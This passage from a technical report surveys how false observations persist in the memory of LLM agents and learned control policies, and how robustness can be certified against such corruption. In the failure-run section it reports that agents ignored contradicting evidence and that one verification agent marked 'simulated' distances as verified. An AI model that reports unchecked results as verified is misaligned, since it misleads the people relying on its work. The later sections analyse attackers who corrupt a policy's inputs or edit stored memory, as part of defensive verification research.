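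| 2 | 89 | 9 more rescues than harms | 0 rescues, 4 harms |
| 4 | 67 | 10 rescues, 1 harm | – |

(In the rows for delays of 1 and 2, rescues after a correct observation were impossible, because these sets contain only tasks that the agent completes when nothing goes wrong.)

The best evidence on the effect of delay comes from the 93 tasks that Xiao and colleagues tested at all four delays. A refresh helped more after an outdated observation than after a correct one, by 14.0, 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 percentage points at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 4 actions. Delaying the refresh by up to four actions therefore didn't clearly make it less useful. But the uncertainty is large: the 95% interval for the immediate refresh is about 2 to 25 points.

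A refresh differs from the repaired run of the three-run test because it adds a correct observation but leaves the false one in the transcript. The gap between the two continuations therefore doesn't measure how much harm the false entry does through memory.

The new information may not be the main reason the refresh works. In one variant, the software issued the "look" command but hid the reply from the agent. At a delay of four actions, this rescued 8 of the 10 tasks that the full refresh rescued. Telling the agent to reconsider its plan without issuing the command produced a net gain of only one task. The benefit may come partly from the interruption itself, as with the replaced facts in Sadi and colleagues' study, but neither experiment identifies the mechanism.

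Because a refresh can also derail a run that was going well, Xiao and colleagues trained a program to decide when to use one. It estimates the probabilities that the agent has received a false observation, that the agent will succeed if it continues, and that it will succeed after a refresh. The program can trigger a refresh 1, 2 or 4 actions after the point of corruption, at most once per run. They trained it on the 93 tasks and tested it on the 75 others, each with a correct observation and with three kinds of corrupted observation.

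Over these 300 runs, the success rate rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, with 11 runs changing from failure to success and 2 from success to failure. The program never intervened when the observation was correct. Most of the gain came from runs with observations that were two actions out of date, where successes rose from 45 to 52, recovering 7 of the 16 successes lost to the corruption. A simpler program, which refreshed about as often but checked only for signs of a false observation, raised the success rate by 2.00 percentage points instead of 3.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

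### Notes that outlast the transcript

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps notes separate from its conversation. The notes contain its plan and a list of facts it treats as verified. When the conversation gets too long or cluttered, the agent can clear it and continue with only the question and its notes.

To see what happens when the notes are wrong, Zhu and colleagues altered entries by hand in runs that had otherwise succeeded. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. The effect depended on when they made the change:

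- If they altered the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end without objecting. It had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan.
- If they altered a fact several steps after the agent had recorded it, the agent often noticed, because the search results that had established the fact were still in the conversation.
- If they altered a fact that the agent had recorded before clearing the conversation, the agent never recovered. The clearing had removed the evidence.

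Zhu and colleagues report these as observed patterns, without counts, so it is unclear how frequent "often" is. Their test also makes errors easier to detect than a corrupted observation would, because they edited the stored note, which breaks the write-once assumption, and left the true sources in view. If a search result is false from the start, the note and its source agree, and rereading the source only confirms the error. The agent would need a second, independent source to detect it.

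Clearing the conversation removes a corrupted observation, as a short window would, but it also removes any evidence that might have exposed a false note based on it. For example, a language model driving the corridor robot might write a false "clear for 4 metres" in its notes at step 12 and clear the conversation at step 15. Under a certificate that covers only the context window, the note would count as a new and trustworthy input at step 16.

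Zhu and colleagues suggest storing each fact with a pointer to its source, so that the agent can fetch the evidence again. This would help if the note had been altered or the fault was temporary, but not if the source is a web page that is still false.

Keeping a full transcript isn't a reliable defence either. On 150 difficult web-search questions, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 answered 30.7% correctly with the notes and the option to clear, compared with 22.7% without them. On one question, the agent without notes decided on turn 5 that a company was Coca-Cola, when it was Bumble Bee Seafoods. It then spent more than thirty turns searching for a song that didn't exist, and gave up on turn 47. The transcript still contained the mistaken premise, followed by the results of 42 searches.

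### Rules learned from past runs

Some agents also carry experience from one task to the next. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared several ways of doing this on three benchmarks with three models. Over ten rounds of practice tasks, agents stored either full records of their runs, or rules and summaries derived from those records, or both. In a fourth design, agents stored only the records. When guidance seemed likely to help with a task, they wrote it from the records and deleted it afterwards.

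The table shows the average success rate on new tasks after the last round. The first row is the average for a standard agent that keeps nothing between tasks (calculated for this report from the paper's results).

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of runs | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Records, rules and summaries | 49.3% |
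| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, every kind of memory was better than none on average. But agents did worse when stored rules were added to stored records than with the records alone. A more direct comparison kept the method of writing guidance the same and changed only whether the agent deleted the guidance or saved it for later. Saving it lowered success in all four settings tested. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 26.7%, for Llama 4 Scout in ALFWorld, and the smallest was from 96.0% to 92.7%, for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same benchmark. Because the experimenters controlled whether guidance was saved, the result is good evidence that saving it did harm in these settings.

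Wang, Panaganti and Zhou explain the harm by what they call error reproduction. A false rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the record of those actions goes into memory, and the agent later derives a new false rule from the record. Deleting the first rule doesn't stop this, because the record is still there. The error can then survive the deletion of every entry that stated it. (Their own design leaves this route partly open, since it keeps the records.)

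The evidence that errors pass from one saved rule to the next is much weaker than the evidence that saved guidance does harm. A rule counted as suspect if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it had retrieved that rule. In most settings, rules derived from runs that had used a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules on harder tasks, which would produce the same pattern even if no errors passed between rules.

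Deliberately false rules did little immediate harm in one small test. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, the agent succeeded on 40% with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with false ones. The difference between false rules and no rules is about one task. Saved rules may do most of their harm in more ordinary ways, such as by being true for the task that produced them but wrong for the next one.

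### What failed runs contain

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) instead examines errors that arose on their own. It covers 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents with different roles work on one task, usually a question that needs web searches or calculation. Claude, a language model, read each complete run and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, how it spread, and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

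The errors usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 71 runs, the first error was in the agent's working knowledge, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page had shown. The table shows how the errors began.

| How the error began | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Invented fact, result or placeholder | 25 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 |
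| Faulty handover between agents | 8 |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 |
| Defective task description | 4 |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 |

At most 8 of these 95 failures began with a corrupted observation, even if every tool and outside fault counts as one. The agents produced most of the falsehoods themselves, then treated them much as they would a false observation. In 74 runs, they kept the error and reused it. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which received it as an observation and acted on it.

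A guarantee that covers only false input from outside would therefore miss most failures like these. The runs took place in closed test environments without attackers, so they aren't evidence that such guarantees are less useful against attackers.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they had it in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verification agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response completely removed the false belief.

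These figures may overstate the problem because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that notices contrary evidence and corrects its belief is more likely to succeed, which would exclude its run from the sample. The sample contains no successful repairs, but this selection would produce nearly the same result even if agents repaired most of their errors. Estimating how often agents ignore contrary evidence would require applying the same analysis to successful runs.

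The annotations are also uncertain, because Wang, Wen and colleagues have no measure of how well the model's judgments agree with those of human readers. They compared its answers with existing human labels for 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 52. However, the human labels mark something slightly different, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

A text search, which doesn't depend on the annotator, showed that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Blaming the wrong answers in those runs on an old error in the transcript could easily be a mistake.

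Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in existing descriptions of failed runs. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, resemble it, because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But an agent that faces the same difficulty twice may make the same mistake twice without the first influencing the second. Records alone can't rule out that explanation, unlike the repaired history in the running-sum experiment.

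Records are even weaker evidence about remedies. Nobody reran the systems, but the annotator judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

### Rewinding the transcript and the files

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, did run agents with this kind of recovery. Their software saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace each time the model makes a decision. Recovery then works as follows:

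1. The agent decides that it can't make further progress and chooses an earlier checkpoint.
2. It writes a short note about what it has learned from the failed attempt.
3. The software restores both the context and the files to that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.
4. The agent continues from there.

Letting a GPT-5.4 agent rewind to an earlier point raised its success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% on 82 software engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent had to meet together. In a stricter comparison, 50 stuck runs were each continued twice from identical copies, once with rewinding and once without. The agent completed the task in 30% of cases with rewinding and 8% without. Because the starting points were the same, this is experimental evidence that rewinding helps agents recover, not only a correlation in run records.

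In one AgentRewind case, an agent caused damage that no change to the transcript could repair. It had to fix a software library and catalogue a set of image files while leaving six deliberately broken files untouched. It fixed the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that could only continue from there made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs to the library. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

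Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Unlike the three-run test, this table doesn't cleanly separate the harm an error does through memory from the harm it does through the world, because restoring only one of the two also creates a mismatch between them. The drop of 21.9 points when the context isn't restored suggests that leaving a failed attempt in the transcript lowers success. But when the software restores the context and not the files, the transcript describes a workspace that no longer exists. That mismatch may explain why this version did worse than the agent with no rewinding, which succeeded on 62.2% of tasks. The table also doesn't measure the effect of a known corruption, since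 the discarded part of a run contains useful observations as well as errors.

The low score without the note is consistent with the annotator's judgment that many agents would repeat their mistake after a simple restore, since an agent with no memory of the failure has little reason to choose differently. However, the agent writes this summary at the end of a failed attempt and keeps it through every later rewind, so a false conclusion in it would remain after the transcript that produced it was gone. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test false notes.

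The method also depends on the agent knowing that something is wrong. In these tasks, a checking program rejected each inadequate submission and described the first requirement that the agent had not met. An agent misled by a plausible false observation may get no such signal. The software can restore files in the workspace, but it cannot undo the effects of network requests or calls to outside services. If a false belief led the agent to send an email, the restored transcript would not include it, and the agent might send it again unless its note mentioned the first one.

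## Proofs about a single decision when the whole window may be corrupted

An experiment can reveal a corruption that changes the robot's action, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A per-decision certificate proves that no corruption within stated limits can change the action. Researchers have built such certificates for policies that read one observation at a time. A policy with a context window may read several corrupted observations at each decision, and each one can affect later decisions while it remains in the window.

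### Bounding the outputs and checking the action

Lütjens et al. and Zhang et al. certify networks that estimate the future reward of each action. The verifier, a program that computes the proof, starts with a range for every input, such as a distance between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. From these ranges it computes a range for every number in the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

The main difficulty is the activation function, often a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the sign of a unit's input z is certain, the verifier can use the function exactly. If z could be anywhere from −1 to 3, the verifier encloses the function between two parallel lines, 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows 0.75. The final range always contains the true outputs, but it may be much too wide because this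 slack builds up from layer to layer.

Lütjens and colleagues don't check whether a corruption could have changed the action their method chooses. The method accepts a separate error limit for each input, which would suit a window because an engineer could set the limit to zero for entries known to be correct.

Zhang and colleagues do check that the action stays the same. Suppose the robot can continue or brake, and the network assigns these actions values of 10 and 6. With the allowed error in distance, the value of continuing might range from 7 to 12 and that of braking from 5 to 8. Although the ranges overlap, braking may still never have the higher value, because the same false distance affects both values and may raise or lower them together. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the difference between each alternative's value and that of the chosen action. If no alternative can have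 a higher value than the chosen action, no allowed corruption can change the robot's choice.

They tested this on four Atari games, letting every pixel change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. For networks trained to keep the bounds tight, they certified 100% of actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. In Pong, they couldn't certify any actions for an ordinary network or for one trained against simulated attacks, although the second still had a perfect score of 21 when they attacked it. A failed certificate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is vulnerable, since the bounds may be too loose.

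In Pong, no allowed corruption can change any action, so the game proceeds as it would without an attack. This guarantees the total reward, but only for the starting conditions that Zhang and colleagues tested. When some decisions can't be certified, the verifier has to follow every action that might result. With six possible actions at each of ten uncertified decisions, that means checking about 60 million runs. The Pong agents read a single frame rather than a stack of frames, so the result doesn't cover policies that use earlier observations.

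If actions are continuous, almost any corruption changes them slightly, so the certificate bounds the size of the change instead. For a simulated hopper whose actions lie between −1 and 1, the range of possible values had an average width of 0.025 for a network trained for tight bounds and 1.448 for an ordinary network, out of a maximum of 2.

Small changes in each action don't guarantee a small loss of reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities. If each reward counts for 1% less per step of delay, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible single reward. The total discounted rewards of two policies can't differ by more than 200 times that single reward, so the bound is informative only if corruption shifts less than about 1% of the probability between actions (original calculation).

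### Counting errors in a window

Suppose each of the robot's readings may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The squares of the errors add up, so the Euclidean size of the error in a window of K readings can reach 0.1 × √K metres, or 0.45 metres for K = 20. A certificate that tolerates an error of Euclidean size 0.1 metres over the whole window covers errors of only 0.022 metres in each of the twenty readings.

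A proof against every window error of size 0.45 is valid but stricter than necessary, because it also covers a single reading that is 0.45 metres off, which the original limit rules out. Keeping a separate limit for each reading avoids this. The Atari tests limited each pixel separately, so a stack of frames would keep the same 1/255 limit but have more pixels that could change.

More corrupted inputs don't necessarily mean a larger change in the action. If each of twenty readings is at most 0.1 metres too high, their average is also at most 0.1 metres too high. A policy that added the readings instead could be off by 2 metres. How much a window increases the risk depends on the policy's weights, but the verifier always has more inputs to bound than it would with a single observation.

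The number of decisions to check also grows. With a window of K observations, one corrupted observation is in the input to K decisions, and k corrupted observations are in the input to at most kK. If K = 20, three false readings that are far apart affect 60 decisions, while three in a row affect 22. Each decision needs a proof that allows for errors in the older entries as well as the newest. If any three readings in a full window may be wrong, there are 1,140 combinations of positions. The verifier can check them one by one, or it can allow errors in all twenty positions at once, which is quicker but makes a proof harder to find.

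If every decision does pass, the guarantee is as strong as the one for Pong. The action at step 10 is the same as in the clean run, so the robot moves in the same way and stores the same action. The window at step 11 then differs from the clean one only in the false reading, and the argument repeats at each later step. The verifier therefore needs to check only windows from the clean run, with the allowed errors added. A single failure breaks this chain, because the robot may then be in a different place with a different action in its record. (This is original reasoning, and it assumes that the random events in the two runs are the same.)

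### One false value shared by many decisions

Separate proofs about steps 10 and 17 each cover every allowed false value, but under write-once corruption the stored value is the same at both steps. Suppose a false reading of 4 metres would cause a wrong action only at step 10, and a false reading of 2 metres only at step 17. One corrupted observation can then cause at most one wrong action, but both separate proofs fail, so they can't rule out two. A joint proof can rule this out by using one variable for the false reading in both decisions.

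Separate proofs for each decision are as strong as a joint proof when the goal is to show that no action changes. If no allowed value changes the action at step 10, and none changes the action at step 17, then no allowed value changes either action. Separate proofs become too pessimistic when a certificate permits some actions to change and has to limit the combined effect of those changes.

For example, suppose the robot adds the difference between its last two distance readings to its speed. If the reading at step 10 is 0.1 metres too high, the difference is 0.1 too high at step 10 and 0.1 too low at step 11, so the two errors in speed cancel. Separate proofs for the two steps would each use the worst case for the step 10 reading, which is an error of +0.1 at step 10 and −0.1 at step 11. Together they would allow the final speed to be 0.2 too high.

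The exact cancellation, however, leaves out how the robot's speed affects its next distance to the obstacle. With one-second steps, the extra speed at step 10 brings the robot 0.1 metres closer to the obstacle. The true distance at step 11 is then shorter, and the speed ends up 0.1 too low. A joint proof therefore needs a model of how the robot moves and what its sensor would report next. The proof also grows with the horizon because it needs a copy of the policy and of this model for every step it covers, and each copy adds slack.

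*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyses a similar loss within a single network. Many verifiers bound one operation at a time and add up the worst cases, even if no single input could produce them all. For the variance that GPT-2 small computes over 768 numbers, treating each number separately overestimates the largest second-order change by a factor of 767. The theorem concerns operations, not time steps, but adding up separate worst cases has the same basic flaw in both.

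### How bounds pass through attention

A verifier can bound an attention layer in four steps:

1. It uses the ranges of the inputs to compute ranges for every query, key and value.
2. It multiplies queries by keys to get a range for every score.
3. It converts the score ranges into weight ranges. A token's weight is lowest when its own score is as low as possible and all the other scores are as high as possible.
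4. It combines the weights with the values to bound the output.

Suppose twenty distance readings have equal scores and each score can move by 0.5 in either direction. Each weight, normally 5%, can then range from 1.9% to 12.5%. If ten readings are 1 metre and ten are 3 metres, the average is normally 2 metres. Giving every reading its largest weight produces an upper bound of 5.0 metres, which is higher than any of the readings. But the weights must add up to one, and with that constraint the largest possible average is 2.46 metres (original calculations).

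As Ataei explains, this exact answer is easy to compute when the values are fixed. The verifier sorts the readings and tries each possible cut-off, raising the scores of the readings above it and lowering the rest. The softmax is therefore not the main obstacle.

The second step is the hard part because a corruption can change the query and the key at the same time. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is then NP-hard, even with two tokens, if each coordinate can vary independently within a range. This means no known method solves every such case in a reasonable time. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case takes polynomial time to compute. The problem is also tractable if each token comes from a short list of alternatives, as it would for a sensor that can report only ten distances.

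This may make old corruptions easier to handle than new ones. At step 15 the robot's newest reading is correct, so if the first layer computes its query from that reading, the query is fixed, and only older keys and values can be wrong. But the first layer's output already depends on the false reading, so the second layer's query can vary. The advantage therefore applies only to the first layer. (This is an inference from Ataei's theorem, not a result in the paper.)

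Practical verifiers use approximate bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bound on the product of a query entry q and a key entry k. If both lie between 0 and 1, the product is at most q and also at most k. For q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the product is 0.18, so q is a nearly exact bound and k is a much looser one. The method they build on always uses the same one of these two bounds.

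Taking the smaller bound each time would be tighter, but the result would no longer be a flat plane, and the number of pieces to track would grow exponentially through the network. Liu and colleagues write the smaller bound with a ReLU, in this example as q − ReLU(q − k), so they can use existing linear bounds for ReLU networks.

### Why one sensitivity constant is not enough

A certificate would be much simpler if attention had a small Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. A verifier could then multiply L by the window's error of 0.45 and compare the result with the margin between the best two actions.

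Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a query q attends to two tokens, one with key and value R and the other with key and value −R. The output is R × tanh(qR). Near q = 0, a small change in q changes the output by about R² times as much, which is 100 times for R = 10 and 10,000 times for R = 100. Kim and colleagues also propose a form of attention based on distances between vectors that does have a Lipschitz constant.

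Standard attention also has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this as a minor restriction because the inputs used in practice are finite in number. Some sensor readings are also bounded, such as those of a distance sensor with a maximum reading. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that on bounded inputs the local Lipschitz constant is at most C√n for n tokens, where C depends on the weights and the input bound. Similar bounds hold with a causal mask.

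In the language models BERT and GPT-2, the measured constant grew roughly as the fourth root of n on ordinary text and as √n on inputs built to be difficult. Going from 20 tokens to 1,000 multiplies the fourth root by 2.7 and the square root by 7.1, so a test on ordinary data could substantially understate what an attacker can do with a long window.

This growth does not conflict with the bound that Lu and colleagues used, which shrinks as the sequence gets longer. That bound limits the effect of one changed input on the final output, whereas the √n bound covers changes to all inputs and outputs of a layer together.

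Even a finite constant is usually too large to be useful. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a bound for one attention head. For 20 tokens, with the input limit and the weight matrix norms all set to 1, the bound is about 37. Constants multiply from layer to layer, so four such layers give about 1.8 million, counting only attention (original calculation). Verifiers that compute ranges around one particular window give tighter bounds because they don't have to cover the worst point in the whole input space.

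### What verifiers can do with trained transformers

Liu and colleagues tested their verifier on ten transformers that classify sentiment, including TinyBERT, a small version of BERT. They ran 140 tasks on each model. The verifier gave tighter results than the earlier method on most tasks but took longer. The user chooses which words may change and by how much, and the other words stay fixed. A window with a few suspect observations has the same form, so the method could plausibly carry over to a single decision of a policy. However, the tested models read a whole text at once and output a class, not an action.

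Ataei tested a more precise method on every attention head of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Every token that a head read could change by a small fraction of its size. The table shows how far the certificate overestimated the worst case, as a share of the full range over which the output could move.

| Allowed change per token | Median overestimate | Tests with an overestimate of at most 10% |
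|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 37% |
| 2% | 21.2% | 24% |

These certificates were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN, a widely used method that passes linear bounds through the network. They were also slow to compute when the query could vary. One calculation took a median of 22 seconds for a head attending to 5 tokens and 382 seconds for 13 tokens. With a fixed query, computing the exact answer took a median of 0.13 seconds.

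A decision transformer with a 20-step window reads 60 tokens. Its network can be much smaller than GPT-2 small, but at speeds close to these, a robot couldn't compute such a certificate before each action. An engineer could still check recorded windows in advance. Ataei's results also cover one head at a time, so they don't show that a verifier can bound a whole network's final action as tightly.

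### From one decision to a closed loop

A closed-loop proof covers the policy and its environment together, usually through reachability analysis, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in. At each step, the verifier bounds the observations those states could produce, then the resulting actions, then the next states. If the set never includes a collision, the robot is safe over the steps analysed.

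One search of recent papers found no closed-loop proof for a transformer policy that reads its own history, but it could easily have missed one. The closest results are for controllers that act on the current observation or state estimate.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) study controllers that take images of simple systems as input, such as a cart balancing a pole. A small change in an arm's angle can alter many pixels at once, and treating each pixel's error as independent would allow images that could never occur. They therefore bound the pixels as functions of the angle. The angle is another shared variable, here across pixels instead of time steps.

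*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) works backwards from failure to compute the set of starting states from which some sequence of allowed errors would lead to it. The paper tests this method on a taxiing aircraft and a rover controlled by a neural network. The attacker can choose a new error in the state estimate at every moment. This is realistic for the paper's controllers, which use each estimate once, but too pessimistic for a window policy if the new errors can also alter readings already in memory.

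One way to extend Lin and colleagues' approach to a window is to treat the window as part of the state. A false reading would enter this larger state once and move through it unchanged until it dropped out, which is write-once corruption. The analysis would also account for the robot's response, so it would be a joint proof over the whole run.

The drawback is that the state becomes too large, which also rules out Kraske and colleagues' computation for a 20-step window. If the robot's state consists of its position and speed, adding twenty readings and twenty past actions increases it from 2 numbers to 42. A method that divides each number's range into ten intervals would then need 10^42 cells (original calculation).

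*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reduces the computation needed for reachability analysis by using controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of regions, which avoids much of the work of bounding a neural network. It also uses failed proofs to work out how to repair the controller. If the controller's input is a window of observations, the number of regions could grow in the same way as the number of cells.

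Storing one range for each of the 42 numbers would take little memory, but it would lose the connections between them. Suppose the robot is between 0 and 1 metres along a corridor with an obstacle at 5 metres, so that a correct reading is between 4 and 5 metres. Two separate ranges would allow the robot to be at 0 metres with a reading of 4, even though the correct reading there is 5. A window contains many readings connected in this way, and the set of states treated as reachable could quickly become too large for us to prove anything.

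A recurrent policy has a smaller memory to track, but verifying it still isn't easy in general. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) includes the result that the emptiness problem for recurrent networks is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every such network whether it accepts any input sequence at all. Limiting the proof to a fixed number of steps avoids the difficulty of unlimited sequences, but the verifier then has to analyse another copy of the network for each step.

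## Proofs about a whole episode when corrupted observations are reused

Following every possible window through a whole episode takes too much computation. Randomized smoothing avoids this by adding random noise to the policy's inputs and treating the policy as a black box. If the noise is much larger than any allowed corruption, runs with and without an attack are statistically almost alike, so their chances of success can't differ much.

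### Policy smoothing step by step

Kumar and colleagues call their version policy smoothing. While the policy is running, each step goes like this:

1. A new observation arrives, and the attacker may already have corrupted it. The attacker knows every past state, action, observation and noise value.
2. The program adds random noise to each number in the observation. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
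3. The program stores the noisy observation, and the policy chooses its action from the stored noisy observations.

To get a guarantee, an engineer runs the noisy policy many times without an attacker and counts how often it succeeds, for example by earning more than a chosen total reward. The count gives a lower bound p on the probability of success, usually at 95% confidence. By the theorem, under any attack with a budget of B for the whole episode, the probability of success is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

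If p = 0.95 and B/σ = 0.5, then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) = Φ(1.645 − 0.5) ≈ 0.87. The policy therefore succeeds at least 87% of the time under the worst allowed attack, even if the attack changes some of its actions.

Policy smoothing is much better suited to small errors than to a sensor that is badly wrong once. The corridor robot's false reading at step 10 is 3 metres too high, so B must be at least 3, and a ratio of 0.5 needs noise with a standard deviation of 6 metres. The robot would have to succeed 95% of the time with that much noise on readings of a few metres. If it can tolerate a standard deviation of only 1 metre, the guarantee falls from 0.87 to 0.09 (original calculations).

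To bound the average total reward, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to many reward thresholds and add up the results. In Cartpole, where a policy earns one point for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, they add up the guaranteed probabilities of surviving to step 1, step 2 and so on.

### Why the theorem covers policies with memory

The proof treats the episode as two alternating systems. The first contains the environment and the policy, and its output at each step can depend on everything that has happened so far. The second adds the attacker's corruption and the noise to the newest observation. Because the first system can use its history in any way, the theorem covers policies that use a stack of frames, a recurrent state, transformer attention over the whole episode, or a running return-to-go computed from true rewards.

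The experiments rely on the write-once assumption that the attacker "acts on each frame *only once*", when the frame arrives. The noise in the frame also stays the same for as long as the policy uses it, so a false frame counts towards the budget only once.

The proof fails if an attacker can edit stored frames. The noise protects a new observation because the attacker has to choose the corruption before the program draws the noise. Once the noisy frame is in memory, the attacker can look at it and choose a small edit that is just enough to change the next decision.

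### What happens if the program draws new noise at each reading

A program could also store the observations without noise and add new noise to the whole window at each decision, but this weakens the guarantee considerably. The derivation below is this report's own; it follows from the theorem but is not a result in the paper.

If the program draws new noise each time the policy reads an observation, each reading counts as a new observation in the theorem. An error of size e that the policy reads K times then counts as K errors of size e, with a combined size of e√K. The same applies to every corrupted observation, so the effective budget for the episode can reach B√K. The guarantee becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √K × B/σ).

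| Readings of each observation, K | Effective budget divided by σ | Guaranteed success, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, or any K with stored noise | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 2.24 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 0.0004 |

Drawing new noise each time an observation is reread weakens the guarantee, because averaging reduces the noise. The average of K independent noisy copies has noise of only σ/√K but keeps the full error, which makes the error easier to detect. If the noise is stored with the observation, rereading returns the same value and adds no information.

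The factor of √K can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a policy's action at each step is its noisy reading of one old observation, and the environment gives a reward if the average of K actions is below a threshold. The noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√K, so an attack that raises the observation by B lowers the probability of success to exactly the value in the formula.

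The table compares the two methods at the same p, but drawing new noise may also raise p, because errors from noise can cancel over several decisions. With K = 20, an engineer could get back to 0.87 by making σ 4.5 times larger, but only if the policy still succeeds 95% of the time with the extra noise. That seems unlikely when the policy gets only one noisy copy of each observation per decision.

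New noise still helps against an attacker who edits memory, because the attacker has to choose each edit before the program draws the noise for the next reading. An edit that stays in place for K readings counts K times.

### An attacker who spends the whole budget at once

Most of the proof deals with the attacker's ability to adapt. In a standard smoothing proof for image classifiers, the attacker chooses one corruption without knowing the noise, so the attack only shifts the mean of a normal distribution. But a policy's first action can reveal the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the second corruption. The noisy observations together then no longer follow a shifted normal distribution, so the standard proof fails.

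Kumar and colleagues replace the standard argument with an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The original lemma identifies the best test for telling two probability distributions apart. Here the two distributions describe clean and attacked runs, and "the policy succeeded" is one possible test. If even the best test can't separate them well, success can't be much rarer under attack. The proof has four steps:

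1. For any attacker who makes random choices, there is one who makes fixed choices and does at least as much harm.
2. Using the whole budget never makes the worst case less harmful.
3. The proof takes the last two corrupted observations and moves the budget for both to the earlier one. With normal noise of equal size in every direction, the worst-case probability depends only on the size of a corruption, so it doesn't change.
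4. Repeating this moves the whole budget to one number in the first observation. This is a single shift of size B in a normal variable, which gives the formula.

In this worst case, adapting gains the attacker nothing, because the noise in each new observation is independent of the past.

The attacker in the last step is a device for calculating the bound. Kumar and colleagues point out that it isn't necessarily the strongest attacker in a given game. The theorem also covers attackers who wait for a more harmful moment.

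### Where the worst case keeps its memory

An appendix to the paper shows that the bound can't be raised without further assumptions, by constructing a one-step game that reaches it exactly. The policy compares one number in the noisy observation with a threshold to choose between two actions, one of which earns the reward.

This policy has no memory, and the game is too short for the environment to need any. In a longer game, the damage could last through the environment alone. For example, one wrong action could drive the robot off a ledge, leaving it unable to earn any more reward.

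Proving that a policy forgets therefore can't raise this guarantee by itself. A contracting recurrent state, a short window and a stable filter all leave the formula unchanged, because a policy with no memory can already reach the worst case. Likewise, a longer window doesn't lower the guarantee if p and σ stay the same and the noise is stored, so a transformer with a 1,000-step window gets the same certificate as a memoryless policy with the same success rate under noise.

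To benefit from forgetting, a proof would also need to assume that the environment recovers from a wrong action. (These implications are original reasoning from the appendix.)

### Experiments with stacked frames

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks, three of which they shortened or simplified. They trained the policies with noise and computed each certificate from 10,000 noisy episodes without an attacker.

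| Task | Frames the policy reads | Length and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | Up to 200 steps, one point for each |
| Mountain Car | 5 | Up to 999 steps, one point for reaching the goal |
| Pong, one round | 4 | About 100 steps, one point for winning |
| Freeway | 4 | 250 steps, a running score |

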